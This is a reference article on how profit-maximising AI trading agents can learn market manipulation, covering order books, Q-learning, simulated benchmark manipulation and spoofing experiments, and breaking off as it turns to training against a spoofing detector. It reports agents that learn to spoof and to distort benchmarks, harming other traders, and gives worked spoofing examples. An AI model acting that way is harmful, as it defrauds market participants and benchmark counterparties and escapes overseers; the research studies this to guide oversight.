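# AI trading agents that maximise profit: how they can distort markets through orders, posts and messages, and how they could be overseen

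## How a trading program influences other traders, and what counts as manipulation

A trading agent is a computer program that chooses and places its own orders in a financial market. Its owner typically gives it a single goal, profit. It can profit by predicting a price change and trading before it happens. It can also cause the change by influencing what other traders believe an asset is worth. Most countries prohibit market manipulation, which covers many ways of moving a price on purpose. Researchers have recently asked whether a program rewarded only for profit might learn to manipulate markets by trial and error, without anyone asking it to. The answer depends on how an exchange fills orders and why other people and programs change their prices when they see an order.

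### The order book and price impact

More than half of the world's financial markets use order books to match buyers and sellers, according to the survey *Limit Order Books* by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010). An order book is the exchange's list of all unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset, arranged by price. Each entry is a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell up to a stated quantity at a stated price or better. Its owner can cancel it until somebody fills it. The highest buy price is the best bid, and the lowest sell price is the best ask. The gap between them is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the mid price.

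A small order book, with prices in dollars, might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 100.04 | 600 |
| Sell | 100.02 | 300 |
| Buy | 100.00 | 400 |
| Buy | 99.98 | 500 |

A trader who does not want to wait sends a market order, which trades at once against the best prices available. Suppose the order is to buy 500 shares. The first 300 cost 100.02 each and the other 200 cost 100.04 each, so the buyer pays $50,014, or 100.028 per share. That is $4 more than 500 shares would have cost at the best ask. The purchase uses up the shares offered at 100.02, so the best ask rises to 100.04 and the mid price rises from 100.01 to 100.02. Traders say that such an order "walks the book", which *Non-average price impact in order-driven markets* (2021) defines as exceeding the quantity on offer at the best price.

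Price impact is the change that a trader's own orders make to the price. In this example it is mechanical, and it would disappear if somebody offered 300 new shares at 100.02. Often nobody does, because the purchase has made sellers reconsider their prices.

Many of those sellers are market makers, firms that post buy and sell orders all day and hope to earn the spread. On stock exchanges they are now typically high-speed programs that set prices by watching trades and other firms' quotes, without researching the company itself, according to *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018). Trading is largely anonymous, so market makers often cannot tell who is behind an order. They earn the spread on orders from noise traders, a loose term for people whose trades have nothing to do with what the asset is worth. They can lose money on orders from traders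 who know something about its value. A market maker that sells at 100.02 to somebody who correctly believes the share is worth 101 has lost 98 cents.

Since the market maker cannot tell informed traders from uninformed ones, it treats every order as weak evidence of what the asset is worth. A buy order may come from someone with good news but is unlikely to come from someone with bad news, so it makes sense to raise both quotes a little after a buy and lower them a little after a sell. Fox and colleagues explain how, over many such revisions, prices come to reflect what informed traders know. The same process lets an uninformed trader move the price if its orders look like those of an informed one.

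An order is therefore a communication as well as a request to trade, because other programs read it and act on it even if the order never trades. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) measured the effects of limit orders, cancellations and market orders, and found that limit orders had a similar impact to market orders, "albeit somewhat smaller". Adding a buy order puts upward pressure on the price, and cancelling it removes that pressure.

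One number that programs can compute from the book is its imbalance:

$$I = \frac{V_{buy} - V_{sell}}{V_{buy} + V_{sell}}$$

Here *V* is the number of shares waiting on each side, counted over the best few prices. The book above has 900 shares on each side, so *I* is 0. If somebody adds an order to buy 1,800 shares at 99.98, *I* rises to 0.5, and any program that treats a high imbalance as a sign that the price will rise has a reason to buy. No shares have traded, and whoever placed the order can cancel it a moment later.

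### Programs that follow rules and agents that learn

Traders have long used computer programs that follow fixed rules. One might sell 1,000 shares every ten minutes until it has sold 50,000, or buy whenever the imbalance between buy and sell orders passes a threshold. If such a program manipulates a market, an investigator may be able to find the rule responsible and the person who wrote it.

The newer kind of program finds its own strategy, a difference that the Wharton economist Itay Goldstein stresses in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. The usual method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (say, current prices and its own holdings), takes an action (buy, sell or wait) and receives a reward, a number that training maximises over time. In trading the reward is usually profit. The agent's policy is the resulting mapping from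 states to actions. During training the agent must also explore, sometimes taking an action other than the one that currently looks best, since otherwise it would never learn what rewards the alternatives bring. Exploration normally declines as the agent's estimates of those rewards improve.

Q-learning, the version in many of the experiments on trading agents, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step it corrects the estimate:

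$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The reward just received is *r*, and *s′* is the state that followed. The "max" term is the estimated value of the best action *a′* available in that state. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones. The learning rate *α*, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The bracket is the difference between the value implied by the latest experience and the agent's previous estimate.

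To see what this means for manipulation, suppose that the agent books the extra $4 from the 500-share purchase as an immediate loss, so *r* is −4. It now holds 500 shares in a market that other traders see rising, and from earlier experience it values the best action in that state (selling to those traders) at 30. With *α* at 0.1, *γ* at 0.9 and an initial estimate of 0, the new value of the purchase is 0.1 × (−4 + 0.9 × 30 − 0), or 2.3. The estimated value rose even though the purchase lost money, and after enough repetitions the agent will make such purchases habitually. The update is the same whether the agent foresaw the price rise or caused it.

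Q-learning reliably finds the best policy if it explores enough and the odds in its environment stay fixed. In a market full of other learning programs, the odds change as those programs learn. Goldstein notes that economists have no established notion of equilibrium for this case, so he and his colleagues observe learning agents in simulated markets. Many studies also replace the table of *Q* values with neural networks so that the agent can choose any order size. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) uses an agent of this type.

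A language-model trader makes its decisions using a large language model, which reads and writes text, so its goal can be given in a sentence. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) places such traders in a simulated market where they privately learn the asset's value each period, uninformed traders send random orders, and a market maker sets the price from the sum of all orders. The language-model traders' instructions explain these mechanics, include the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your total profit over all periods," and mention no forbidden practices. Between periods, the model can leave itself notes of up to 60 words, so it can adapt by reading about its past without any update to a table or a network.

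### Four channels of influence

Trades are the most expensive way for an agent to influence other traders. An agent that buys shares to push their price up must pay the rising price and then hold shares it may not want.

Unfilled orders cost a trader nothing, but there is a risk that someone will trade against them. In spoofing, a trader places orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others misjudge supply or demand.

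Public text reaches both people and the many programs that turn news and social media posts into buy or sell signals. An agent that can write can change those signals at almost no cost, without placing any orders until it is ready to profit. Text and trades also work well together. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 142 manipulation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought between 1990 and 2001, in which a single scheme could combine trading with rumours, false news and encouragement from brokers.

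The last channel is signals or messages to other programs. Language-model agents can write to each other in plain words where their operators allow it. Simpler agents cannot, but they all see the price, which can act as a signal even when no program has sent a message. Goldstein describes simulated traders that learn to hold back because a price beyond some threshold sets off aggressive trading by the others.

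### Why the line is hard to draw

Manipulation generally means creating a false signal or an artificial price. A false signal makes others believe something untrue about supply, demand or the asset itself. An artificial price reflects somebody's effort to move it rather than the information and needs of people trading for other reasons.

Both notions are hard to apply because honest trading can look the same as manipulation. Any large honest purchase also moves the price, and every honest limit order also changes the imbalance. Cancelling an order proves little by itself, since traders have good reason to withdraw one when the price no longer suits them. An analyst who decides that a share is underpriced, buys for ten days and sells once the price has risen leaves the same trading record as somebody who bought for ten days to push the price up and then sold to those who followed. Fox and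 colleagues add the case of a trader who buys and sells at a lucky moment, unaware that the market is reacting more strongly to purchases than to sales. She has done nothing wrong, but her orders match those of a manipulator.

Fox and colleagues conclude that manipulation depends on the trader's purpose, and that trading is manipulative when its expected profit comes solely from the trader's own effect on the price. In a much-cited 1991 article, Daniel Fischel and David Ross had argued that nobody could reliably identify such a purpose from conduct, that a ban would deter useful trades, and that the law should abandon the concept of manipulation. Fox and colleagues concede part of this but argue that some manipulators can be identified because, before the main purchase, they have to test the market with small orders to find out how easily the price moves.

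That clue is worth less when the trader is a learning agent. Exploration is itself a form of testing the market, and an agent explores whatever policy it will later settle on. (What purpose could mean in law for a program that has none is a separate problem.)

### When profit alone favours manipulation

A reward for profit alone makes manipulation the best policy only when three conditions hold. The agent's actions must move the price. Other traders must react in a way that keeps the price from reverting immediately. And the agent must hold, or be able to build, a position that gains more from the price move than the move costs to cause.

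Fischel and Ross believed that the last condition almost never holds for a trader who simply buys and then sells. If a purchase pushes the price up because it looks informed, a sale of the same size should look equally informed and push the price back down. The trader also buys at the ask and sells at the bid, so the strategy loses money on average and no law is needed to deter it.

The argument is sound if prices respond equally to buying and selling. Fox and colleagues illustrate the unequal case with an invented trader, Mani, who buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days, starting from a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.10. Each day's purchase raises both quotes by 10 cents. He then sells 1,000 shares a day for ten days, but each day's sale lowers the quotes by only 5 cents. They put his average purchase price at $10.55 and his average sale price at $10.75, so he makes $2,000 on 10,000 shares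 at the market makers' expense.

Huberman and Stanzl's *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* defines a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. A round trip is a series of trades that sums to zero, so the trader ends with the same position it started with. The paper distinguishes temporary price impact, which affects only the current trade, from permanent impact, which carries over to later prices. It proves that if permanent impact does not vary over time, it must be proportional to trade size to rule out price manipulation.

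Suppose, for example, that all impact is permanent and grows with the square root of trade size, so that one block of 100 shares moves the price by 1 cent and nine blocks traded together move it by 3. A trader buys nine blocks one at a time, paying 1 cent above the starting price for the first, 2 for the second and so on up to 9, an average of 5. It then sells all nine at once. The sale lowers the price by 3 cents, so the trader sells at 6 cents above the starting price and makes 1 cent a share. If impact were proportional to trade size, the same sale would lower the price by 9 cents, and the trader would lose 5 cents a share.

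*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested a learning agent in a simulated market with this kind of flaw. The agent had 21 steps and had to finish with no shares. It started with no information about how prices responded to trades, but after 500 practice rounds it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last. At intermediate volatility, this strategy made a profit in tests and beat a conventional method that was given the correct formula for prices but had to estimate its parameters from limited data. At low volatility, the conventional method did better.

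This is weaker evidence about profit-seeking than it first appears. The training reward included a term that rewarded buying as well as profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues report that reversing the sign of that term produces an agent that sells first, so the direction of the scheme depended on the reward. Prices followed a formula, and the simulation had no other traders who could have grown suspicious. At the highest of the three volatility levels, which the researchers derived from real data on Microsoft shares, no method made a statistically significant profit over 1,000 test runs, not even the strategy computed with full knowledge of the market. A manipulation that is possible in theory can still have too small an effect, relative to ordinary price movements, for an agent to learn from it.

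Theorists also disagree about how often the flaw exists. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) presents a model in which large trades move prices less than proportionally to their size, yet no round trip is expected to make a profit, at least when profit is measured in logarithms of price. An earlier model by Jim Gatheral combined nonlinear impact with a different pattern of price recovery and did permit manipulation. Whether manipulation is possible depends heavily on how prices settle after a trade, which is difficult to observe.

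Real markets also change through the day. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives the example of euros against dollars, which trade thinly during Tokyo hours and heavily once London and New York open. A trader could buy when purchases move the price a lot and sell when sales move it little. Fox and colleagues list other predictable asymmetries, such as the run-up to an earnings announcement, when market makers are especially afraid of insiders, and a book with unusually few orders on one side. They think such opportunities are fairly rare, but they cite Adam Clark-Joseph's work on eight high-speed traders in US stock-index futures who regularly lost money on small orders and at times made considerable money on large ones. He interprets this pattern as probing for a fragile book before trading against it. The evidence is indirect, but a trading program could plausibly learn this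 kind of behaviour by trial and error.

None of these asymmetries is necessary if the agent already has something to gain from a different price. *Meta-CTA Trading Strategies and Rational Market Failures* (2022) states the condition as an inequality:

$$N \, \Delta S \geq N_r \, \Delta C$$

A trader holds *N* units of an asset and makes a round trip of *N_r* units, which loses *ΔC* per unit but moves the price by *ΔS*. If the holding is large enough, the trader gains more on it from the price move than they lose on the round trip.

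Fox and colleagues illustrate this with the American case of *United States v. Mulheren*. One morning John Mulheren's firm bought 75,000 shares of the conglomerate Gulf & Western, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Minutes later the investors Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn offered their 6,715,700 shares to Gulf & Western, which had agreed to buy at the market price. The extra 25 cents brought them $1,678,925, while Mulheren lost $64,406 on his purchase. A jury convicted Mulheren, finding that he had bought the shares as a favour to Boesky, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 1991.

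That gain depended on a private deal tied to a public price, and such deals are common in finance. Derivatives, floating-rate loans and portfolio valuations all use benchmarks, which are published prices computed from market trades. *From Means to Medians* (2025) notes that the contracts tied to a benchmark can be large enough to give one party a reason to shift it, and cites the Mango Markets case, in which a trader used $10 million to distort the price feed of a cryptocurrency platform. An agent that holds such a contract only has to learn that certain losing trades go together with larger gains on the contract, even if the market does not react unevenly.

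## A trader that learned to move a benchmark

A group at the University of Michigan has built a simulated market in which one trader holds a contract of this kind. The researchers wrote the manipulator's trading rule themselves in the first version and trained a learning agent in a later one.

The scandal over LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks can borrow from each other, prompted *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019). According to the paper, more than $300 trillion of loans depended on LIBOR, yet it was calculated from figures that interested parties reported themselves. After the scandal, regulators and academics pushed for benchmarks based on actual trades. These are probably harder to distort, but US and UK regulators have also fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating exchange rates.

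### The simulated market

The market has one asset and an order book. The asset's underlying value fluctuates around an average of 100,000 price units, and at each time step it moves 5% of the way back to that average. A run lasts 10,000 steps. Ten background traders and one manipulator arrive at random, each about once every 200 steps. On arrival, a trader cancels its old order, gets a noisy reading of the underlying value, and offers to buy or sell one unit, with equal probability. No trader may be more than 10 units long or short.

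Shearer and colleagues give each background trader a reason to trade by assigning it private values, which are the amounts a unit is worth to that trader above or below its market value. These values represent an investor's own reasons for holding or selling the asset. The trader adds its private value to its estimate of what the asset will be worth at the end of the run, then aims for a random profit between 0 and 1,000. If it values a unit at 100,200 and draws a profit of 600, it bids 99,600. It also accepts any existing offer that gives it a large enough fraction of that profit. If the fraction is 80%, it needs a profit of 480, so it takes any offer at 99,720 or below. Economists call these zero-intelligence traders because they price their orders at random within limits.

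When the run ends, the simulation computes the benchmark as a volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. This is the total money paid in all trades divided by the number of units traded:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Here *p* is the price of each trade and *q* its size.

VWAP is a fairly demanding test for a manipulator. Shearer and colleagues chose it because *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) found that, of the formulas it studied, VWAP best resists manipulation by traders who can split their orders. Suppose ten trades of 100 units take place at $10.00, and a manipulator splits a ten-unit order into ten single-unit trades at $10.10. The simple average of the twenty prices is $10.05, but the VWAP is about $10.001 because the manipulator's trades make up less than 1% of the volume.

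### What the manipulator did

The manipulator trades in the same market, but it also has a holding *ψ* in the benchmark, which is either 40 or −40 units. Its total profit is

$$V_{total} = V_{market} + \psi \beta$$

With a holding of 40, the trader gains 40 for every unit the benchmark rises, and with −40, it gains 40 for every unit the benchmark falls.

In the 2019 experiment, the manipulator prices orders like a background trader, then shifts every price by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its contract. If a higher benchmark helps, it bids more when it buys and asks for more when it sells. Shearer and colleagues gave it five possible shifts: 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. They then looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no trader would do better by switching to another strategy on its list. They simulated each combination they examined at least 50,000 times.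 To keep the number of combinations manageable, they approximated the ten background traders with a smaller group.

They repeated the exercise in three kinds of market, from one with small changes in value and very noisy information to one with large changes and accurate information, and for both directions of the contract. Every setting had an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500. It lost money in the market by trading at prices worse than its own estimate of the value, but the gain on the contract more than covered the loss. It could have chosen 5,000 but did not, so the larger shift was evidently no more profitable. One likely reason is that a buyer willing to pay 5,000 too much still trades at the best offer in the book.

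This version shows that manipulation was the best choice on a short list, since the manipulator already knew which way to push. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) kept the setup of one manipulator with outside holdings among zero-intelligence traders, and added manipulators trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. These manipulators also did worse in the market and significantly better on their benchmark holdings. *Reinforcement Learning, Algorithms, and Manipulation Law*, a law paper by Barr and co-authors, bases its argument about liability on such an agent, which trades heavily at a loss, shifts the benchmark and recovers more than the loss through its contracts.

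The result has since become a standard example in AI safety research. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, reproduces a chart of the learning agents' average profits and describes the agents as "misleading others about market conditions". The manipulator can mislead people outside the market who rely on the benchmark, but it cannot mislead the background traders about the asset's value, because they do not base their view of it on its price. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts the same passage and chart, so the two reports count as one account of one line of experiments.

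### Who gained and who lost

The background traders gained because whenever the manipulator paid too much for a unit, one of them received the excess. Shearer and colleagues conclude that these traders, as a group, have no incentive to stop the manipulation or to avoid trading with the manipulator. An overseer who waits for complaints from people who trade with a manipulator may therefore receive none.

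The losers are whoever holds the opposite side of the benchmark contracts. They may not trade in the market at all, and the simulation leaves them out. This explains why, surprisingly, manipulation raised the total surplus of everyone trading in both papers. The total includes the manipulator's gain on its contract but not its counterparty's equal loss.

The surplus from trading itself fell because the manipulation left units with traders who valued them less. Suppose a trader who values a unit at 100,400 sells it for 101,500 to a manipulator who values it at 100,000. The seller gains 1,100 and the manipulator loses 1,500, so together they are 400 worse off. The manipulator makes the trade only because of the contract. Shearer and colleagues add that a distorted benchmark does wider harm, which they did not measure. For example, if a reference rate for loans is wrong, banks may lend at rates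 that do not reflect their customers' risk.

### How large the outside position must be

An example with invented numbers shows when such a scheme is profitable. During the period that sets a benchmark, other traders exchange 5,000 units at an average price of $20.00. An agent buys 1,000 more at $20.30, then resells them at $20.00 after the period ends, losing $300. Its purchases raise the benchmark, which is the average price over the period, by 5 cents to $20.05 ($120,300 divided by 6,000 units). If the agent has contracts that pay out on 10,000 units of the benchmark, it gains $500 on them and makes a net profit of $200.

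The trades cost the same whatever the size of the contracts:

| Units of the benchmark held | Gain on contracts | Loss on trades | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $150 | $300 | −$150 |
| 6,000 | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| 50,000 | $2,500 | $300 | $2,200 |

The break-even point of 6,000 units is also the total volume in the benchmark period, and this is no coincidence. Suppose the agent buys *q* units at *d* dollars above the price at which others trade, and they trade *V* units. It loses *qd*, and the benchmark rises by *qd*/(*V* + *q*). With contracts on *H* units, its net result is

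$$\frac{H\,qd}{V+q} - qd$$

This is positive only if *H* is larger than *V* + *q*, meaning that the contracts must cover more units than the market trades while the benchmark is being set. How far the agent overpays affects the size of its profit or loss, but not whether the scheme is profitable.

This rough rule assumes that the agent's purchases leave all other trades unchanged. In practice, the purchases may use up the cheap offers and force later buyers to pay more, which would lift the benchmark further at no extra cost to the agent. The agent may also be able to hold less of the asset by selling it in another market while buying in the one that sets the benchmark. The simulation had only one market, so it did not allow this.

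Moving the benchmark is less profitable in a deeper market. If other traders exchange 50,000 units instead of 5,000, the same purchase lifts the benchmark by only about 0.6 cents. The contracts on 10,000 units then bring in $59, and the agent loses $241 overall. A deep market therefore protects a benchmark as long as the contracts do not grow along with it. They often do, and the contracts that settle on a benchmark can cover far more of an asset than the trades used to calculate it. Some exchange-rate benchmarks have also used only a few minutes of trading on a single venue, so the relevant volume can be small even when the whole market is enormous.

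### How much the designers built in

The most important part of the setup was the contract, which the researchers gave to the manipulator at the start and counted towards its profit. The agent did not have to learn to acquire contracts first and move the benchmark afterwards, which would be much harder because the reward comes so late. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that an agent which already has such a position can learn to trade at a loss to increase the position's value, without anyone telling it to manipulate. That situation is realistic enough, since a firm may hold benchmark contracts for ordinary reasons, such as hedging, and reward a trading agent for the firm's combined profit.

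The contract was also large for this market. It covered 40 units, four times the most that any trader could hold of the asset itself. The 10-unit cap did not prevent the manipulation because it applied only to the asset. A cap on contracts could remove the profit if it were low enough relative to trading volume. Shearer and colleagues tested only contract holdings of 40 and −40, so their results do not show how small the contract would have to be in this market for the profit to disappear.

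The other traders hardly responded to the manipulator. Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* describes zero-intelligence traders as ignoring the order book. The version in the benchmark experiment looks at the best available price, but only to decide whether to accept it. It estimates the asset's value from its own readings. Because the underlying value returns to its average quickly, a trader that arrives 100 steps before the end gives its current estimate a weight of less than 1% when it forecasts the final value. The rest of the forecast is the average, 100,000. For nearly all of the 10,000 steps, the background traders are therefore almost certain of what the asset is worth, whatever the manipulator does.

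In the search for equilibria, they could adapt only by choosing among five levels of willingness to accept an existing offer. They could not become suspicious of high bids or raise their own estimates because somebody else was buying.

More realistic traders could make manipulation easier or harder. Traders who learn from prices might read the manipulator's purchases as good news and raise their own bids, which would help it push the price up. Traders who recognised the scheme might sell to it in large quantities at ordinary prices, which would make the price harder to raise. The experiment does show that an agent can move a benchmark without persuading anyone. In ordinary price manipulation, the price has to stay up long enough for the agent to sell, but with a VWAP, the agent's own trades stay in the average even if the price falls back a moment later.

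From the exchange's records alone, an overseer would see a trader that repeatedly buys at poor prices, which might be a sign of incompetence or urgency. To find out why it keeps doing so, the overseer would also need to see the trader's contracts and compare their size with the volume traded while the benchmark is being set. It would be simpler for the agent's owner to leave the contracts out of the agent's reward, because an agent rewarded only for its results in this market would have no reason to accept the losses.

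### Experiments in 2026

Recent simulations extend this research but do not repeat the benchmark experiment. They mostly test whether an agent can profit from moving prices when it has no outside position.

Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned to buy gradually and sell all at once, but their market was very favourable to this scheme. They assumed that permanent price impact grows with trade size to the power of 0.1, so a trade of 15 units, the largest they allowed, moves the price only 1.3 times as far as a trade of one unit. Under a square-root rule, it would move the price 3.9 times as far. In a simplified version of the strategy, with one speed for buying and another for selling, the best position to build shrinks as impact becomes closer to proportional to trade size. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and selects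 strategies) found a similar pump-and-dump pattern in a market with trend-following traders.

Unlike the benchmark experiment, *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a crowd that responds to price changes. Its 20,000 retail traders are more likely to buy after the price has risen over the previous five days. After a rise of about 10%, each buys with a probability of 65%. A small neural network controls a single institution and aims for the highest possible return over 2,000 trading days. It develops a repeating four-phase cycle of manipulation. An even simpler network, given only the price and its own position, also produces repeated cycles, with a return of 50% in its best run.

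The rules of this market helped the institution considerably. It could place simultaneous buy and sell orders, known as wash trades, which by assumption push the price up. The model also halves the strength of the crowd's herding while the institution is selling, on the theory that the institution can sell by stealth. The market is therefore designed so that prices respond unevenly to buying and selling, much as they did for the invented trader Mani. The network still had to learn how to exploit this, but the experiment cannot show how often the same opportunity arises in real markets.

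*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) has less bearing on whether profit alone leads to manipulation. It trains several types of trader with two reinforcement-learning methods, and represents manipulation by rewarding agents for trading with the current price trend and for trading a lot. Agents that trade this way have learned behaviour the researchers rewarded directly. The benchmark agent received no reward for overpaying, but learned to do it because the contract made it profitable.

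## A trader that learned to spoof, and the attempt to train it not to

The benchmark manipulator lost money by trading at bad prices to influence the benchmark. A spoofer avoids most of that cost by moving the price with orders it intends to cancel, a practice US law prohibits.

### How a spoof works

In the small order book from the beginning of this reference, buyers want 400 shares at $100.00 and 500 at $99.98, and sellers offer 300 at $100.02 and 600 at $100.04. A spoofer owns 300 shares that it could sell at once for $100.00 each.

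The spoofer first places an order to buy 1,800 shares at 99.98. Nobody can sell to that order until the 400 shares wanted at 100.00 have traded, so the spoofer is unlikely to buy by accident. As in the earlier example, the order raises the imbalance to 0.5. Another program responds by buying the 300 shares on offer at 100.02 and bidding 100.03 for 300 more. The spoofer sells its shares to that bid and cancels the large order.

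| Step | Best bid | Best ask | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.00 | 100.02 | 0 |
| Spoofer places the order for 1,800 shares | 100.00 | 100.02 | 0.50 |
| Other program buys 300 and bids for 300 more | 100.03 | 100.04 | 0.67 |
| Spoofer sells 300 shares at 100.03 | 100.00 | 100.04 | 0.64 |
| Spoofer cancels the order for 1,800 shares | 100.00 | 100.04 | 0.20 |

The spoofer receives $9 more than it would have at the start. The other program pays $60,015 for 600 shares worth $60,000 at the best bid, so it is down $15. The remaining $6 goes to whoever was offering shares at 100.02, who had no part in the deception.

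### Why traders keep reading the book

The trick works only on traders who use the order book, and they could protect themselves by ignoring it. Wang and Wellman tested whether they would in 2017, in what they describe as the first computational model of spoofing in a dynamic market. Their market resembles the one in the benchmark experiment, with 28 or 65 background traders. Some are zero-intelligence traders. The others use a method called heuristic belief learning, which estimates from recent orders how likely an offer at each price is to trade. A buyer then chooses the price *p* that maximises

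$$(v - p)\, f(p)$$

where *v* is what the unit is worth to the buyer and *f*(*p*) is the estimated chance that a bid at *p* will trade.

Suppose a unit is worth 100,200 to a buyer. A bid of 100,000 has a 50% chance of trading, for an expected gain of 100, and a bid of 100,100 has a 90% chance, for an expected gain of 90, so the buyer bids 100,000. Now a spoofer places a large order to buy at 100,050 that stays unfilled. The method counts unfilled bids as evidence that any lower bid would fail too, so the estimated chance at 100,000 drops to, say, 40%. The expected gain from that bid falls to 80, so the buyer raises its bid to 100,100. Sellers count the same order as evidence of demand and ask for more.

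Wang and Wellman wrote the spoofer's rule by hand. From step 1,000 onwards, the spoofer kept an order for 200 units just below the best bid, in markets where each side of the book held 12 or 30 units on average. *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?*, a 2020 study of another artificial market, found that a spoofer could profit by showing more orders than were already waiting in the book. Wang and Wellman's spoofer had the unrealistic advantage that its fake order could never trade, because it reacted instantly and everybody else traded single units.

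Prices rose in every setting where some traders read the order book, and those traders lost more than the zero-intelligence traders gained. The spoofer benefited only modestly. Wang and Wellman compared a trader that bought cheaply, spoofed for 1,000 steps and then sold with one that waited between buying and selling. Average profits were 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without it in the smaller market, and 50.5 and 46.3 in the larger one, so spoofing added about 2% and 9%.

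The researchers then let the background traders choose their strategies again, knowing that a spoofer was present. Fewer of them read the book, but in most settings some still did because the information remained useful. Markets where some traders read the book also generally produced larger total gains from trade, even with the spoofer active. Hiding the book would therefore prevent spoofing but also sacrifice considerable gains from trade.

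### An agent that was never told to spoof

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) was an early use of reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that its model had a preset list of honest and manipulative actions and assumed that manipulation moved prices, so the agent only had to learn when to manipulate.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a Q-learning agent ordinary actions, none of them improper by itself. It could buy a fixed number of shares immediately, offer to buy them slightly below the current price, sell everything it owned, cancel its open orders, replace them at a new price, or do nothing. Its reward was its dollar gain or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small cost for each request it sent to the exchange.

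The simulator, ABIDES, is open source and models each trader separately. Byrd filled it with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders who bought or sold when the price moved away from their own estimate of the asset's worth, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book's imbalance. Only the fast traders could be misled by large unfilled orders.

Byrd trained each version of the agent for 10 simulated market days and tested it for another 10, repeating the experiment ten times. A restricted agent that could only buy at once, sell or wait earned $405 a day. The agent with all six actions earned $23,644 a day when Byrd set its order size at 750 shares, $120,997 at 1,500 and $61,764 at 2,500. A spoofing program Byrd wrote by hand averaged $88,985.

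Byrd also ran the agent's orders through a spoofing detector that scores behaviour from 0 to 1, because an agent can profit without spoofing. The average score was 0.755 across all order sizes, compared with 0.842 for a simple hand-written spoofing policy and 0.000 for an honest one. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to spoof. The average does not show how many of the training runs ended in spoofing. It could be the same if the agent spoofed in most runs and not at all in a few, or if it spoofed intermittently in all of them.

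The book readers lost far more than the agent made. With orders of 2,500 shares, nine of the ten readers lost an average of $756,587 a day each, and the fastest lost $214,718. Together they lost about $7 million a day, and the agent made less than 1% of that. Almost all the rest went to the 1,000 other traders, who gained from the readers' mistakes much as the seller at 100.02 did in the small example. Most of those trading alongside the manipulator therefore had no reason to complain, as in the benchmark experiment.

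### How much depended on the simulation

Byrd's agent had a much easier problem than a real trading program would. Its only information about the market was seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares and whether it had open orders, and Byrd had already confirmed that a spoofing policy built from the same facts and actions would make money. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, at least 600 times faster than any book reader's, which made it easier to cancel an order before it traded. Even so, the agent had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd attributes to fake orders that traded by accident. The book readers also kept following the imbalance however much they lost, whereas some of Wang and Wellman's traders stopped following it.

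In *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, Warlick (2024) replaced Byrd's agent with a neural-network agent that takes in continuous information such as prices. The new agent also learned to spoof, but it often learned to trade profitably without spoofing, perhaps because it could predict the other traders better. This suggests that an agent is less likely to spoof when it has better alternatives, but the evidence is weak because the source is a short summary of a student project and doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

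*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu et al., 2024) varied how actively a market maker supplied orders and found that spoofing was much less profitable in liquid markets, including for a strategy derived by reinforcement learning.

The best evidence that the incentive exists outside simulators is an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025). It derives the conditions under which any algorithm that finds a market maker's best long-run strategy would manipulate the order book. The market maker wants profit but dislikes holding a large inventory. If it needs to sell, it posts a genuine sell order and a large buy order. The buy order makes the book look buy-heavy, so other traders hurry to buy, expecting the price to rise, and the sell order is more likely to trade. The market maker gains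 by trading sooner or more reliably, so the manipulation can be worthwhile even if the quoted price does not move.

García Arenas checked the conditions against data on heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, and concludes that algorithms would learn to manipulate that market. A market maker that is more tolerant of inventory risk would do so more often, presumably because an accidental purchase matters less to it. No learning algorithm traded on Nasdaq, and the conclusion depends on traders responding to a false imbalance as they do to a genuine one. The thesis also describes strategies in which the market maker does not mind if the misleading order trades, and uses the word spoofing only for cases where it prefers that the order go unfilled. A rule about intended cancellations would therefore cover only some of the manipulation that such an algorithm might learn.

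### Training against a detector

A simple rule about single orders can't prohibit spoofing, because placing and cancelling orders is normal. Byrd therefore trained a neural network to recognise spoofing and used its score to influence the agent.

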